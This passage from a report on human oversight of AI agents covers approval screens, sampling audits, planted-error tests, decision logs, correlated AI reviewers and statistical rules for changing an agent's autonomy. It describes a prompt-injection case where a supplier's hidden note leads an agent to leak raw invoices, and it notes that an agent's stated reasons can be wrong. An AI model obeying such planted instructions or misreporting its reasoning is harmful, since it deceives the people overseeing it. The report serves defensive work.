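The objection is strongest when an action loses its value within minutes and could also do large, irreversible damage. Someone who had to approve it that quickly would probably do so carelessly. The company can split such an action into pieces small enough that a hard limit keeps the worst loss bearable, or it can decide not to automate it. *Assured Autonomy* (2025), which approaches agents from operations research, similarly argues that a more autonomous system needs more explicit constraints and stricter control of rare, large losses. An agent also has to be more reliable to work alone than to work under supervision. *Towards a Science of AI Agent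 Reliability* (2026) notes that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

### What an approval screen must show

A reviewer can approve an action that looks harmless but completes a harmful series. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file and later asking to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

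Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in procurement, email and document tasks. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The last column applies the results to the container bookings in the cost model, where each wrong booking costs $40,000.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Net value of approval per booking |
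|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | $82 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | $142 |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | $180 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | $214 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the violation depended on several earlier steps. With either of the last two screens, people approved seven of 30 such requests. Unsafe requests were also far more common than they would be in a real queue.

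For the 40 containers, the screen should first show the planner's instruction that the parts must arrive by March 14, then show that the proposed ship arrives on March 18 and the factory runs out of parts on March 15. Each fact needs a link to its source, and if the carrier hasn't confirmed the arrival date, the screen should show that too. The planner also needs to see the cancellation deadline and what happens if nobody answers. If the agent changes the ship or the price after approval, the approval no longer counts.

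For the fund, the screen should put the total value of the plan first and show the weights before and after the trades, the age of the prices and any known withdrawals. A longer list of warnings isn't necessarily safer, since Citigroup's trader dismissed a list of 711, most of them out of view. Technical detail can also hide what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and in 31 of them the approval request showed a command instead of its effect.

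Reviewers need an option besides approving or refusing an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products let the user edit an action before approving it, and four of Magentic-UI's 12 users asked for a third option. With an edit option, a planner could correct a fact instead of refusing the booking.

### Keeping reviewers effective

Planners still need to check a random sample of the bookings the agent makes on its own, because if they choose which ones to check, they will probably pick those that look odd. If 2% of bookings are wrong, a sample of 60 a month has a 70% chance of including at least one mistake. If the planner recognises only 60% of mistakes, the chance of finding at least one is about 52%. The sample should also include shipments for which the agent raised no alert, in case it has stopped monitoring them.

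The company tests its reviewers by inserting wrong proposals into the queue, and code prevents these from taking effect even if someone approves them. Hsu and colleagues propose such tests for financial agents. They would count an agent as supervised by approval only if the logs show people taking time over requests and sometimes changing or rejecting them. They would classify an agent whose manager approves every plan within seconds by how it operates in practice, regardless of its settings.

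A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If planners catch 12 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. To get that many results, a small company would have to combine those of all its planners over many months. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge staff. Combining the results would also reduce the risk of misuse.

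To follow Mitchell and colleagues' advice on breaks, rotation and unaided practice, the importer's planners could review for no more than two hours at a time and rebook by hand one day a month. Once a quarter, the fund's manager could work out a rebalancing plan before seeing the agent's. Writing down one's own answer first keeps the agent's proposal from influencing it, but takes too long for every booking.

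When something goes wrong, the company has to be able to reconstruct the decision from a log. Ren and colleagues list five things the log must contain: timestamped inputs, the agent's stated reasons, the link between the order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all five. The agent must not be able to change the log, and its stated reasons may be wrong, so they need to be checked against the other entries. For a container booking, the log would contain the schedule the agent read at 3:00, the carrier's reply, the calculated loss, the screen the planner saw, and the planner's decision.

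| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Screen that shows instructions, history and consequence | Tested elsewhere, including on office procurement tasks |
| Random sampling of routine actions | Proposed for agents, with support from a mathematical model |
| Planted errors | Tested elsewhere, with coding agents and a simulated personal assistant |
| Recording one's own view first | Tested elsewhere, in other decisions made with AI advice |
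| Breaks and rotation | Proposed for agents, based on research into attention in other work |
| Manual practice | Proposed for agents, based on experience in industrial plants and cockpits |
| Log that allows one decision to be reconstructed | Partly in use for trading orders, otherwise proposed |

### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI can read every action without getting tired. It could compare each booking with the customer's emails, check whether a trading plan fits the investment policy, and flag orders that ignore stock in transit. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, an automatic checker stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

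The danger is that both AIs make the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second related to the first. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

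Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18, so the nine reviewers were equivalent to about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they judged sentences, which is very different from judging bookings. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors, across suppliers and across two kinds of AI judge, and only a small gain from adding a second one.

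Giving the reviewer a different source of information may therefore help more than using a different model. If the agent and its reviewer both read the same outdated port schedule, they will both approve the wrong ship. The reviewer should estimate the arrival time from the ship's position, or get the share price from a second data supplier.

An AI reviewer and a person can also miss the same errors. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped only 5% of the commands the checker had missed. At that rate, if an AI reviewer missed 22 wrong bookings, a planner would catch about one of them. The planner would be more useful contributing facts that neither AI has.

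The AI reviewer should be able to block an action or send it to a person, but not to waive an approval that the rules require. The company should also test the reviewer with planted errors, and repeat the test after every update to the agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that an AI judge's error can change with the version of the agent it judges, even if the judge stays the same.

### Widening and narrowing autonomy

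Companies often leave an agent's autonomy at its first setting. Locus describes logistics firms that still confirm decisions by hand after eighteen months of evidence that they could delegate them, because nobody has defined what would justify changing the agent's autonomy and nobody is responsible for deciding to change it. Companies should write down the criteria for a change, and who decides on it, before the agent starts.

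A run of good results supports less than it seems to. If an agent is wrong with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of n correct actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Actions with no mistakes | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
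| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row covers the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, which *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) warns about. One mistake in 300 actions raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

In the cost model, requiring approval for the $40,000 bookings costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate falls below about 0.9%. The importer would need about 335 correct bookings in a row to support a rate that low, which takes about two months at eight approvals a day. Someone also has to check how each booking turned out, because an approved booking can still be wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If planners notice only 60% of mistakes, 300 bookings without a known mistake support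 an upper bound of about 1.7% on the error rate.

The fund can't collect such a record, because at six large plans a year, 335 plans would take more than 50 years. The 60 orders within a plan don't count as 60 separate tests, since one wrong price could spoil them all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some actions are too rare for their own record to justify more autonomy. The manager should therefore keep approving the large plans, which would take a few hours a year.

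If the record is long enough, the company can widen autonomy in steps. The importer might raise its threshold from $18,000 to $25,000, wait for another 335 bookings in the new range, and then decide again. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists minimum observation periods, staged value limits and human approval among the possible conditions for such a step. A record applies only to the setup that produced it, so after a change of model, instructions or tools, the importer should return to the previous threshold until the new version has its own record.

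Narrowing an agent's autonomy should be faster than widening it and need no meeting. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an agent gain autonomy only with a person's explicit authorisation, but lose it automatically when people have to correct its work too often. The importer could require approval again for a type of booking after two serious mistakes in 100 bookings. If the agent's true error rate had risen to 3%, this rule would catch it within 100 bookings about 80% of the time. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would trigger the rule by chance about 9% of the time, giving the importer some extra reviews to do.
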